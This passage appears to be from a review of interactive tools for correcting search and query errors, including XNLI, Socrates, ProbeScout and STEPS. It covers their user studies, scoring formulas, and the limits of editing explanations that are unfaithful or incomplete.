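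XNLI lets users read the explanation and correct errors in the same place. Suppose someone asks for movies that earned "no less than 100M", and the tool keeps those that earned less than 100 million. The explanation lists this filter. When the user points to it, XNLI highlights "gross", "less" and "100M" in the request, which shows that it missed "no". The user can then change the filter directly, and XNLI suggests a wording that it would interpret correctly next time.

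Feng and colleagues had 12 people reproduce target charts with XNLI and with a version without the explanations. Accuracy was 96% with XNLI and 81% with the other version, and completion times did not differ significantly. The comparison does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the controls and suggestions that came with them. Participants also had a target chart to compare with their own, which made errors easier to find than in ordinary use.

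People consulted the explanations about as often for unexpected results (79 of 95, or 83%) as for expected ones (125 of 149, or 84%), so surprise does not seem to have made them more likely to look. They may have checked so often because they had just been trained on the tool and knew that researchers were watching.

In 42 of the 79 cases, people used XNLI's controls or suggestions. In the other 37, they only read the explanation and made any changes to the request themselves. They preferred the controls for small changes, such as a different limit, and preferred to reword the request for changes that involved several steps.

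### Choosing an answer instead of labelling examples

People can correct some searches without finding what caused the error. PhotoScout, for instance, infers a rule from photos that the user marks as right or wrong. But several rules may fit the same photos, and labeling becomes tedious and error-prone when a photo contains many people.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions instead. In its example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She provides one edited photo, in which she is blonde and smiling. From this photo, the tool cannot determine whether to leave only Alice unblurred, or everyone who is blonde, or everyone who is smiling. So it describes an imaginary photo that contains Alice, a smiling person who isn't blonde, and a blonde person who isn't smiling, and Alice chooses which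 of them should stay unblurred.

Socrates looks for questions that are easy to understand and rule out many candidate programs whatever the answer is. It measures the second property like this:

share ruled out, at least = 1 − (programs in the largest answer group / all remaining programs)

If 20 programs remain and the four answers fit 8, 6, 4 and 2 of them, any answer rules out at least 1 − 8/20 = 60% of the programs.

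Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on image search, image editing and two kinds of data transformation. Socrates identified the intended program in every task, while earlier methods that had people label examples failed on up to 36% of the tasks. People also answered Socrates' questions 38% more accurately than they labelled examples.

This strongly supports asking about meaning when the system can list the possible meanings. But if the intended program is not among the candidates, the user cannot select it with any answer. A language model also translates the logical conditions into the wording of the answers, so a mistranslation could lead the user to rule out the right program.

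The imaginary photo also hides the detector's mistakes, because the question states who is blonde and who is smiling. Alice could choose the right rule and still find her face blurred in a real photo where the detector did not recognise her.

### Correcting how an image search uses its detectors

ProbeScout, an image search tool presented by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeScout*, lets people mark which property of an image the system got wrong. For a search for Hyundai hatchbacks, it scores each photo separately for "Hyundai" and "hatchback". In simplified form, it combines the scores like this:

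score = (Hyundai score)^a × (hatchback score)^b

The exponents a and b start at 1. The tool also adjusts the result slightly for the photo's overall similarity to the request.

Suppose a Hyundai sedan scores 0.95 for "Hyundai" and 0.30 for "hatchback", for a combined score of 0.285. A Hyundai hatchback scores 0.85 and 0.80, for a combined score of 0.68. The user marks the sedan as wrong and confirms that "hatchback" is the property it lacks. If ProbeScout then increases b to 1.5, the sedan's score falls to about 0.16 and the hatchback's only to about 0.61. The same change applies to every photo, so one correction can lower the scores of other sedans too.

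Feedback can also change how ProbeScout calculates the score for a single property. The score is a weighted average of the scores from eight small detectors, and feedback changes the weights but not the detectors. If all eight give a sedan a score between 0.7 and 0.9 for "hatchback", every weighted average will also fall in that range, so changing the weights can't correct the mistake even if the user states the fix perfectly.

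The tool shows the ranking before and after a correction, which helps people check whether the system applied the fix as they intended and whether it made other results worse. The user can also undo the correction.

On 17 search tasks, ProbeScout had an average precision of 83%, compared with 66% for the best embedding method. These figures are for the ranking before any human feedback, so they don't show that corrections help. Lv and colleagues illustrate feedback with two case studies, which they selected from repeated trials. The cases show how someone can correct a search with ProbeScout, but not how often corrections succeed.

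### Why editing an unfaithful explanation may change nothing

Editing works in STEPS because each step of the explanation corresponds to a part of the query. If a language model had written the explanation instead, it might have described the flight query as covering "the first quarter of 2022" when it covered only January. The social scientist would see nothing to change. Even if she suspected an error and asked for an update, STEPS's method would detect no difference between the old and new text and would leave the query unchanged.

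The opposite mistake is also possible. If the query covered the whole quarter but the explanation mentioned only January, she might correct the explanation and make the system change a query that was already right.

Explanations like those of ExaRanker and GenEx do not affect a document's score. If a user deleted "because it mentions a splint" from such an explanation, the page's rank would not change. The system could treat the edited explanation as a new query, but the user would then be rewording the search and would know no more about what caused the first result.

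An explanation can also be accurate but cover too little of the decision. In the photo search system GRASP, the named concepts have little weight in the ranking, so deleting a wrong one from the list would probably not change the results much.

STEPS and SQLucid largely avoid these problems by generating their explanations with fixed rules, so their results may not apply to explanations a language model writes freely. A tool with freely written explanations could at least run the search again after each edit and show what changed. If nothing changed, the user would know that the edit had not corrected the search.
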